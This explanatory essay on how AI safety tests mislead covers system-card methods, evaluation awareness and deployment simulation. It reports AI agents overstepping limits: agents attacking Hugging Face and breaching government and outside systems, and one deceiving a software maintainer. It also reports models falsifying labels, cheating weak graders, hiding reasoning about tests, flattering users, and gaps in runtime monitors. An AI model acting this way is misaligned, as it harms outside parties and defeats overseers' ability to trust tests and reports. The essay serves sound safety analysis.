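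The card covers harmful requests, health advice, factual errors, respect for restrictions and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. It also covers dangerous abilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. These are some of the tests:

| Subject | Tester | Version and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | OpenAI | Model alone |
| Conversations with teenagers | OpenAI | Protections for under-18s on |
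| Respect for restrictions | OpenAI | Model alone |
| Malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads | Gray Swan | Safeguards on |
| Deception and sabotage | Apollo Research | Near-final version |
| Attacks outside the assigned task | UK AISI | Pre-release version in a simulation, cybersecurity filters off |
| Biological knowledge | SecureBio | Pre-release versions, filters off |
| Attempts to get past the safeguards | Four private companies | Safeguards on, and testers could see which layer had blocked them |

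The card therefore describes several versions of Astra, some with the filters and monitors that surround the public product and some without.

### Prompts chosen because models failed them

OpenAI built its main test of harmful requests from real conversations that its existing models handled badly. It warns in the system card that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, and gives similar warnings about its tests of teenagers' safety, mental health, factual errors and deception in coding. Hard prompts are a sensible way to find faults, since a model would pass nearly all of a random sample. But, as in the earlier example of deleted files, the failure rate on hard prompts doesn't show how common the fault is in ordinary use.

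Choosing prompts this way can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose an old model and a new one each mishandle 100 of the same 10,000 conversations, with 30 failures in common. Both score 99% on the full set. On a test made from the old model's 100 failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 70%, although neither is safer.

Something similar affects one of the card's most striking results. On a fixed set of prompts designed to trick models into giving high-risk help with biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the time and Astra 97.3%. OpenAI says it expected older models to score low because the prompts were designed to defeat them. Much of Astra's improvement is probably real, since half the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Gray Swan also found Astra more resistant to a different kind of attack, hidden instructions.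 With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate of its attacks fell from 27.0% against Sol to 8.5% against Astra.

### Testing one version and releasing another

Safeguards can change test results a lot, and they affect some models more than others. In simulated office work, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests when it ran without OpenAI's confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user first. With the policy, which users get by default, the rate was 7.4%. Astra's rate was 6.8% without the policy and 4.3% with it. Someone who took the rates without the policy to be those of the released products would overestimate Sol's about fivefold and Astra's by about 60%.

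Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. On a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Astra scored 63.3%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning threshold. It had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. Astra's actual knowledge could lie anywhere between the two figures, and OpenAI uses the higher one as a precaution.

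The safeguards also depend on how a customer connects to the model. OpenAI runs a monitor that looks for signs that Astra is exceeding the user's instructions and can pause the conversation. For some API requests, the monitor can raise an alert but can't stop the agent automatically. It doesn't cover one of the APIs, because Astra can't reason and use tools there at the same time. Even where the monitor works fully, it runs alongside the agent, so harm can happen before it intervenes.

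Other developers also release one model with different sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of the same model. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, so a result for Mythos in those fields would not describe Fable, the configuration most customers use.

### GPT-4o and the fault nobody measured

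On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it became noticeably more flattering. It also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained its mistakes on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users given it in trials seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported flattery. OpenAI also had no test for flattery among those it used to decide on a release. It gave more weight to the good test and trial results than to the experts' vague unease, and released the update.

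A larger user trial might not have helped. The trial measured whether people liked the model, and people often like being flattered, so the flattery could have raised the score. Training had the same weakness, because OpenAI had begun to use ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. OpenAI believes this weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the numbers looked good. It also promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to testing by hand and let volunteers try some updates early. The experts' unease had been the best warning available, but it was hard to act on because they hadn't identified the fault. The new tests can measure flattery, but the first sign of the next unexpected fault may again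 be an expert's vague impression.

### Long runs and crowds of agents

A typical test gives one agent one task. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's investigation, published in August, found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR, the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

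Rare behaviour in single agents becomes likely in a crowd. In a later test on similar problems, OpenAI found that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases. If 1,200 agents each had that chance independently:

chance that at least one tries = 1 − 0.998¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 91%

This calculation covers only the first attempt. Once one agent reaches the others, their behaviour is no longer independent, and a test of agents working alone can't show how many would join in. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that none of its measurements cover communication between agents working for the same user in the same Codex session, although its staff had noticed it in internal testing.

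Long conversations are also hard to test. OpenAI simulated Astra's use on its employees' past coding tasks by leaving the earlier conversation unchanged and having Astra produce only the final turn. This could show how Astra would respond to other models' work, but not how its own choices might build up over a long conversation.

### What changes after release

The flattering version of GPT-4o was an update to a model people had used for almost a year. Products now change faster. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card on 22 September 2026. Fifteen days later it published a new card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for updated versions of both. It had also added an appendix on 29 September about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. An always-on agent can use the same model as a chatbot but has many more opportunities to act without anyone watching.

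Published results also change. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after release because it had configured the test wrongly. It also updated a test of whether models try to get round a blocked action, and Sol's rate rose from 5% to 7.3%. A new card's figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones first released, so a model's name doesn't always identify the system that produced a score.

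Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that the problem would become much worse if models went on learning from their users. At present, developers generally freeze a model, test it and release it, so the results stay valid until the next update. In the essay's hypothetical example, a coding assistant learns continuously. Users who object to its refusals often turn out to have a legitimate reason, so it gradually refuses less, although nobody has attacked it. The results of its original refusal test are then out of date.

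Oxford AIGI thinks large-scale continual learning is still some way off for the most advanced models. GPT-4o was a milder case, since OpenAI trained it partly on users' approval but could test the result before release. Frequent updates are only part of the difficulty, because testing each update helps only if the tests cover the fault it introduces.

### What the cards said and what the agents did

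The Hugging Face attack shows how a system card can leave out a behaviour that is easy to find once somebody tests for it. After the incident, OpenAI gave models the hardest problems from the same benchmark and planted a shortcut on systems outside the task. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. The tasks were extreme and the usual safeguards were off, so the 55.4% figure does not estimate how often the model does this in ordinary use. But OpenAI had not built this test before July, so no earlier card could have reported its result.

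Anthropic's public statements also gave little warning. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, says the company had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk". Six days later, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, the earliest in April. One of the models was Mythos 5, the configuration of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards.

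Both statements can be true. A risk assessment estimates the chance of serious harm, and a low estimate doesn't rule out a model going beyond its task. Human mistakes in setting up the tests also contributed to the breaches. But anyone who took "very low" to mean the model would stay within its task would have been wrong.

UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, which retells a Live Science article, reports that on 18 June an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research Australian health spending gained access to a government statistics service and three other government systems. The statistics service holds aggregate figures, separate from the systems that store individual claims. Australian authorities criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to report the incident.

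The other case involved OpenAI and Anthropic agents in UK AISI's cybersecurity tests. In 10 of 122 runs, they took real actions that the researchers had not authorised. At worst, an agent tried to slip harmful code into open-source software by deceiving its maintainer.

Difficult or blocked tasks contributed to several of these incidents. The Hugging Face agents were working on very hard problems, and the Australian agent had run into obstacles. UK AISI found that some of its tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as set up. Real users often ask for things that turn out to be impossible, but tests made only of solvable tasks would rarely put an agent in this position.

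### Safeguards off, and a different ranking

UK AISI then built a simulation based on such incidents and tested a pre-release version of Astra in it. Other models simulated the response to each of the agent's actions, so the agent could not reach any real system. The result differed sharply from those of three of OpenAI's own tests.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a blocked action | 5% | 0% |
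| Looked for a way round a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked planted systems outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Completed an attack on outside software in UK AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The first three rows are from the Astra card, which describes UK AISI's test but gives no figure for Sol. The last row is from a TNW report of 28 September. Astra did better than Sol in all of OpenAI's tests shown here and much worse in UK AISI's. Skill may explain part of the reversal, because the last row counts completed attacks and Astra is much better than Sol at cybersecurity. The situations also differed, as OpenAI planted only two services for Astra to attack, while UK AISI simulated a task in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident.

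The 29.2% doesn't measure how often the public version of Astra attacks anyone. OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity filters for the test, and few customers set tasks like these. In one comparison, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, which makes the result harder to interpret, as the next section explains.

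The test is more informative about what could happen if the filters failed or a developer ran Astra without them, as developers do in their own evaluations. In a group of runs likely to provoke such behaviour, Astra always considered in its reasoning what the task allowed, but it often went ahead anyway.

The short version of the card, *Safety overview* (2026), includes none of this. In it, OpenAI says that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but does not mention UK AISI's test. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the full card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, but the overview has no such warning.

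### What outside testers can publish

Outside testers can find problems that a developer misses, but the developer often controls their access and sometimes what they publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model whose system card OpenAI published on 19 November 2025. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its report.

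METR discloses the approval requirement at the top of the report, and the requirement doesn't prove that OpenAI changed anything. But readers can't tell from an approved report what METR might have had to leave out. METR's later post on GPT-5.6 Sol is more reassuring, because METR stated that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.

METR also relied on OpenAI for facts it could not check. OpenAI assured it, for example, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR says it did not verify these statements. Its finding of low risk covered only the danger of AI greatly accelerating AI research or surviving independently of people. METR did not assess misuse or the model's alignment.

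Testers also often have little time. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. It found that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the testing period was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested. UK AISI did not complete its planned tests of how well people could monitor Astra when it was working as an agent.

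Gray Swan, by contrast, pays for its public assessments itself and has the final say on their conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. It also works with developers, including OpenAI on the Astra card and Nvidia on a set of new tests. It still named an Nvidia model as the most vulnerable to hidden instructions, with a 94.3% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed.

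### The model OpenAI held back

Internal tests can also catch faults before customers encounter them. In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help, but in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

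OpenAI described the problem more mildly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work. Either way, OpenAI scrapped a major release because of its own test results while competing hard with Anthropic for business customers. It had begun testing more thoroughly for such faults after the Hugging Face attack, so the attack may have helped it catch them.

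This is good evidence that pre-release tests can catch such behaviour, but to estimate how often they do, one would need to know how many models with similar faults had passed. OpenAI's explanation, as Bloomberg quotes it, also gives no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how much worse GPT-6.1 was than the Astra already on sale.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. In the meantime, the company had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring in 0.8% of cases, the lowest rate of any model. That is encouraging, but a model that doesn't cheat on its task might still do more than the task calls for.

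Holding back a release protects customers, but it can't prevent incidents during development. The Hugging Face attack came from agents in an OpenAI evaluation. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian account of an Axios report from 24 November, says that OpenAI and Anthropic employees find some unreleased models harder to control in internal tests, and that some may never reach the public. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risks. The public might never see a system card for such a model, even if its developer used it every day.

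## Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

Apollo Research gave little weight to GPT-6 Astra's low rates of sabotage, partly because the model often recognised that it was being tested. That objection could apply to almost any safety test, but it combines three claims that each need their own evidence: that a model can tell a test from real use, that it says so in its reasoning, and that it behaves differently as a result.

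Suppose the agent repairing the login page notices that every customer in the database is called "Test User". It may recognise a test and write nothing about it, or write "this is probably a test" and then do what it would have done anyway. The test is misleading only if the agent changes its behaviour, for example by leaving the security log alone because it thinks somebody is probably checking.

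### Telling a test from real use

In an early study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83. This means that, given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The human comparison group did better, with an AUC of 0.92.

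Newer models seem to be better at recognising tests. UK AISI asked two Claude models, after an interaction, whether it had been a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detection rate rose from 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6.

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reused 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. For each pair, the researchers measured the difference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. The average of these differences gave them a direction along which they could score any other prompt. In all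 six open-weight models they tested, the scores separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUC above 0.7 at the layer where the method worked best.

Benchmark questions look different from chats. Heidari and colleagues cite a study of 37 open-weight models whose judgements about whether a prompt was a test mostly followed the prompt's format. A question with four lettered answers looks like an exam question, and recognising it as one gives a model no reason to behave better.

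Donnelly and colleagues distinguish between a model recognising an exam question and recognising that somebody is testing its behaviour. The second kind of recognition is the main concern for a safety test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, Qwen3.5-27B remarked in 34.5% of its answers that it was looking at a test question, but never that somebody was testing its behaviour. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it remarked that it was looking at a test question in 0.5% of its answers and that somebody was testing its behaviour in 14.0%.

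### Why spoken awareness is only a lower bound

Most published figures measure how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this rate had risen from 2% to 20.6% during part of the training of OpenAI's o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, explains that at that stage OpenAI was rewarding the model for success at difficult tasks and had not yet begun safety training. The 20.6% applies only to tests of alignment, such as whether a model falsifies a log. On tests of ability, the model never said that somebody was testing its alignment.

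System cards from 2026 describe the same trend, though their summaries don't always give a number. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes spoken test awareness as "significantly higher than in prior models". Its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports significant rates of awareness, which the models don't always put into words. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

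A fall in how often a model mentions that it may be in a test is not reassuring, because the model can still recognise tests when asked. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, recognition when asked rose to 45.5%, while the share of interactions in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who saw only the unprompted rate would conclude that awareness had dropped by about four-fifths.

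The 45.5% may overstate how often the model suspected a test, because the question may prompt a thought it didn't have while working. The rate at which a model voices suspicion while working is a lower bound on how often it suspects a test, and some of those suspicions are wrong. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a comparison of six models by the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, in which models said they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real uses.

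OpenAI had the same difficulty with o3. One test puts the model under pressure to falsify a log. Between the end of the training stage described above and the released version, reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about graders. OpenAI said it could not yet tell which.

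Methods that read the model's activations might settle this, but they are not reliable yet. Heidari and colleagues found almost no relation between a prompt's internal score and whether the model mentioned a test, with correlations below 0.19 in every model. To check such methods, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, while saying nothing about tests in its reasoning. They then used three kinds of method to predict the sign from the model's activations. The best reached a median AUC of 0.72 over four datasets and did no better than chance on one of them. They tested only one model, and its sign mostly followed exam-like formatting, which ought to have made the sign easier to predict.

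### What happens when researchers change the belief

To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to change what the model believes while keeping the task the same. The simplest way is to tell the model whether it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) added one of several notes to 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests, in English and five Indian languages, and gave them to four open-weight models. The table shows how much each note raised the refusal rate compared with no note.

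| What the note said | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the product | +2.5 points | +0.4 points |
| Responses are logged and a safety team reviews them | +7.1 points | +1.8 points |
| This is a formal safety test | +13.8 points | +3.9 points |

Telling the model that it is being watched explains little of the effect, since the first note also says that responses are logged. The rise for harmful requests appeared in every model and every language. However, these are fairly small models with their reasoning switched off. A note that mentions safety also hints at the answer the tester wants, and a model that has to work out that it is in a test doesn't get that hint.

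*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a similar but far smaller experiment with a much newer model. peralice used a task with a planted opportunity to cheat and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

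Other observations by peralice support the result. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the other planted traps, but it cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have a flaw. Its overall tendency to lie and exploit weak graders seemed about the same as Claude Opus 5.5's, which had cheated in the traps about three times as often. If so, the traps made Fable 5.2 look more honest than it was.

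Anthropic has used a more direct method since its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Its researchers find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to "this is a test", suppress it while the model works (a technique called steering) and see whether the model behaves worse. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this led to "modest increases" in some misconduct, mainly in going along with harmful instructions and misuse, and had little effect on other tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports much the same result, with little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with its awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering, so awareness can't fully explain why it behaved better than they did.

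These effects could be underestimates. thezvi notes that steering Opus 4.6 made it talk less about being tested but may have done little to reduce its unspoken awareness. If so, Anthropic measured the effect of removing only part of the model's belief that it was being tested. Steering can also damage a model's answers. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, one model returned empty answers when they steered it too strongly.

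Other researchers have edited the model's written reasoning, and their results conflict. In Heidari and colleagues' summary of this work, Apollo and OpenAI found that reasoning about being in a test made covert misconduct less likely. Aranguri and Bloom found that it raised refusals by Kimi K2.5, whereas Knecht and colleagues found little effect in open-weight models. One possible reason is that deleting a sentence about a test doesn't stop the model from recognising the test. Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on documents about how evaluations are designed, and those models received safer scores without mentioning tests.

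Recognising a test can also affect a model's score for ability. On two of the 1,266 web-search problems in the BrowseComp benchmark, Opus 4.6 gave up on an honest search, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. Those two problems make up about 0.16% of the score, too little to change a ranking.

### How much does awareness flatter the latest models?

For Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, an investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores how far awareness of a test shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness was judged to have influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

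cheema's complaint is that the card says almost nothing about the direction or size of the influence. A model that refuses to help with a crime partly because it suspects a test might have refused anyway. The figure also depends on readings of the model's internal state, and the results from Donnelly and colleagues are a reason to be careful with those, although they tested different methods on a much smaller model.

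Even so, one can work out what the 43% would mean under a simple assumption. Suppose that awareness prevented all misconduct in the transcripts it influenced, and that those transcripts would otherwise have gone like the rest. Then:

rate without awareness = measured rate ÷ (1 − share influenced)

If the audit found misconduct in 2% of transcripts (an invented figure), the rate without awareness would be 2% ÷ 0.57, or about 3.5%. This correction would be too small if the scenarios that look most like tests are also the most tempting, and unnecessary if the model would have behaved well in those scenarios anyway.

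### Too favourable, or merely unrealistic?

The usual worry is that safety results look too good because models recognise the tests. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says the company's models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The report also warns that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which would make it look less capable than it is.

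Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite when they compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although they mentioned being tested far more often there. Infobae reports that the researchers attribute the worse results to how the models interpreted the test's purpose. Runs in which the model identified the purpose correctly succeeded 61.3% of the time. Success fell to 22.8% when the model interpreted the test as one of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it was given, presumably because it treated the warning as one of those instructions. The researchers say they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

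A model may also behave worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) note in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem absent. Steering several open-weight models towards or away from test awareness had effects on safety that differed from model to model. This makes it hard to interpret UK AISI's simulation, in which Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs. As an estimate of deployed behaviour, that figure is too high if Astra attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, and too low if it held back in other runs because it expected a grader.

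Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 suggests another reading of the results. Wondering about a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case the same suspicion would protect real users. thezvi thinks this should not be hard to check. Anthropic could see whether the model also becomes suspicious during real misuse attempts, and whether it refuses more often when it does.

The evidence that recognising a test makes a model look safer than it is is strongest for refusals and obvious traps. In these tests, models have mostly behaved more safely when told about the test and less safely when their awareness of it was suppressed. Anthropic found little effect on deception and power-seeking. When a model can easily mistake a test's purpose, it is uncertain whether awareness raises or lowers its safety score, so it would be wrong to lower every score by a fixed amount.

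More realistic tests would help whichever interpretation is right. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts, and replayed user conversations look much more like real use to a model than invented ones do. But OpenAI warns that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can still reveal that such a test is a test, and that a setting that seems real to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next.

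## Can behaviour after release be forecast before it?

Replaying real users' conversations makes a test harder for the model to recognise. If the developer picks the conversations at random, the share of bad replies is also an estimate of how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use, which the developer can check after release.

OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. Its web page *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) summarises the method. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the full results, including some that are less favourable than the summary.

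Suppose that somebody planning a budget is chatting with the old model and asks it for 18% of 2,450. The simulation has five steps:

1. Sample. OpenAI picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message, here the request for the percentage, and removes everything after it.
2. Answer again. The new, unreleased model writes the next reply.
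3. Search. An automated audit looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Count. Another model, acting as the grader with fixed instructions, labels each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. Check. After release, the same grader counts the same things in real conversations with the new model.

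The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not noticeably improve their estimates.

They tested the method on the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content or the treatment of vulnerable users, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

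OpenAI sampled only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from its own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. The main results therefore describe ordinary chats, and a company that runs agents through the API can't assume the same rates apply to its agents.

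### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues measure the error of a forecast as a ratio:

error = forecast ÷ actual rate, or actual rate ÷ forecast, whichever is larger

If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have a 1.5-fold error, and a perfect forecast scores 1. A ratio suits this data because, in 100,000 replies, some kinds of misbehaviour occur about once and others more than 300 times. An error of 10 per 100,000 would matter greatly for the rare kinds but hardly at all for the common ones.

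The median error was 1.5-fold, although OpenAI says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. Across 60 release-category pairs, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But even a forecaster who copied last year's rates could expect a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others.

Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a harder test. The researchers compared the simulation with the hard prompts that OpenAI uses in its system cards, which cover nine of the categories. In 13 cases, the actual rate rose or fell by at least 1.5-fold between one model and the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%).

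Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism. Every model had passed all of the extremism prompts, so their scores tied, and the researchers counted ties as wrong answers. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. The ties are still a weakness of the hard prompts, because the rate of extremist content did rise and fall in actual use. In the other 14 cases, where rates changed by less than 1.5-fold, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, so neither was much better than chance.

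### The forecast of no change

A developer could also skip the simulation and forecast that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The researchers' main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its overall score was slightly worse. The score penalises a forecast more heavily the less likely it made the actual count. The p-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

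These are some of the rates behind that result, all per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
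| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did best on lying about tools. Its forecast was within 5%, whereas a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of 3.2. For made-up facts, the simulation forecast that the rate would halve, but it rose by a fifth. These two categories affect the overall score by almost the same amount in opposite directions. The comparison therefore depends heavily on a few common kinds of misbehaviour, and a p-value of 0.66 doesn't prove that the simulation adds nothing.

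Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that moved by at least 1.5-fold, and in only 3 of the 9 that moved less. But the no-change forecast is easy to beat in the first group, because it is by definition at least 1.5-fold wrong there, and nobody knows before release which categories will be in that group. A developer who sees a simulated rate triple can't yet tell whether the rise is real, as it was for lying about tools, or due to a fault in the simulation.

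### Were the forecasts made before release?

OpenAI says on its web page that it "pre-registered" its GPT-5.4 predictions, but the paper's appendix gives a more complicated history. Researchers pre-register a prediction by filing it, along with the method for judging it, before they know the outcome, so that they can't adjust either to fit.

OpenAI filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on 20 April. According to the paper, nobody on the team looked at the actual rates until the next day. The researchers then found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, both of which had favoured the simulation.

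| Version of the forecasts | Closer than no change | Closer than hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after the update | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The April forecasts were blind, so the team could not tune them to the results. That is a real safeguard, although outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for it, and people inside a company can hear how a released model behaves without opening the data. But the paper's title claims that safety can be predicted before release, and the only GPT-5.4 forecasts made before release were the ones from March, which did not significantly beat either alternative.

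Williams and colleagues call the April forecasts "outcome-blinded", publish all three versions, and say the final comparison with hard prompts should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. None of this appears on the web page. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective from the start.

### Faulty simulation or changed users?

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people ask the new model for different things. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4 itself. This gives a third rate, the replay rate, and the total error is then a product:

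actual ÷ forecast = (actual ÷ replay rate) × (replay rate ÷ forecast)

The actual and replay rates involve the same model and users, so any difference between them comes from the simulation. The replay rate and the forecast share a model and a simulation, so they can differ only because their conversations differ. Suppose the forecast is 16 per 100,000, the replay rate 20 and the actual rate 30. The simulation then makes the forecast too low by a factor of 1.5 and the changed conversations by a factor of 1.25, for a combined factor of about 1.9. If one of these errors raises the forecast and the other lowers it, they can cancel, and the forecast can be accurate by luck.

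For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that produced replies differently from the real ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this.

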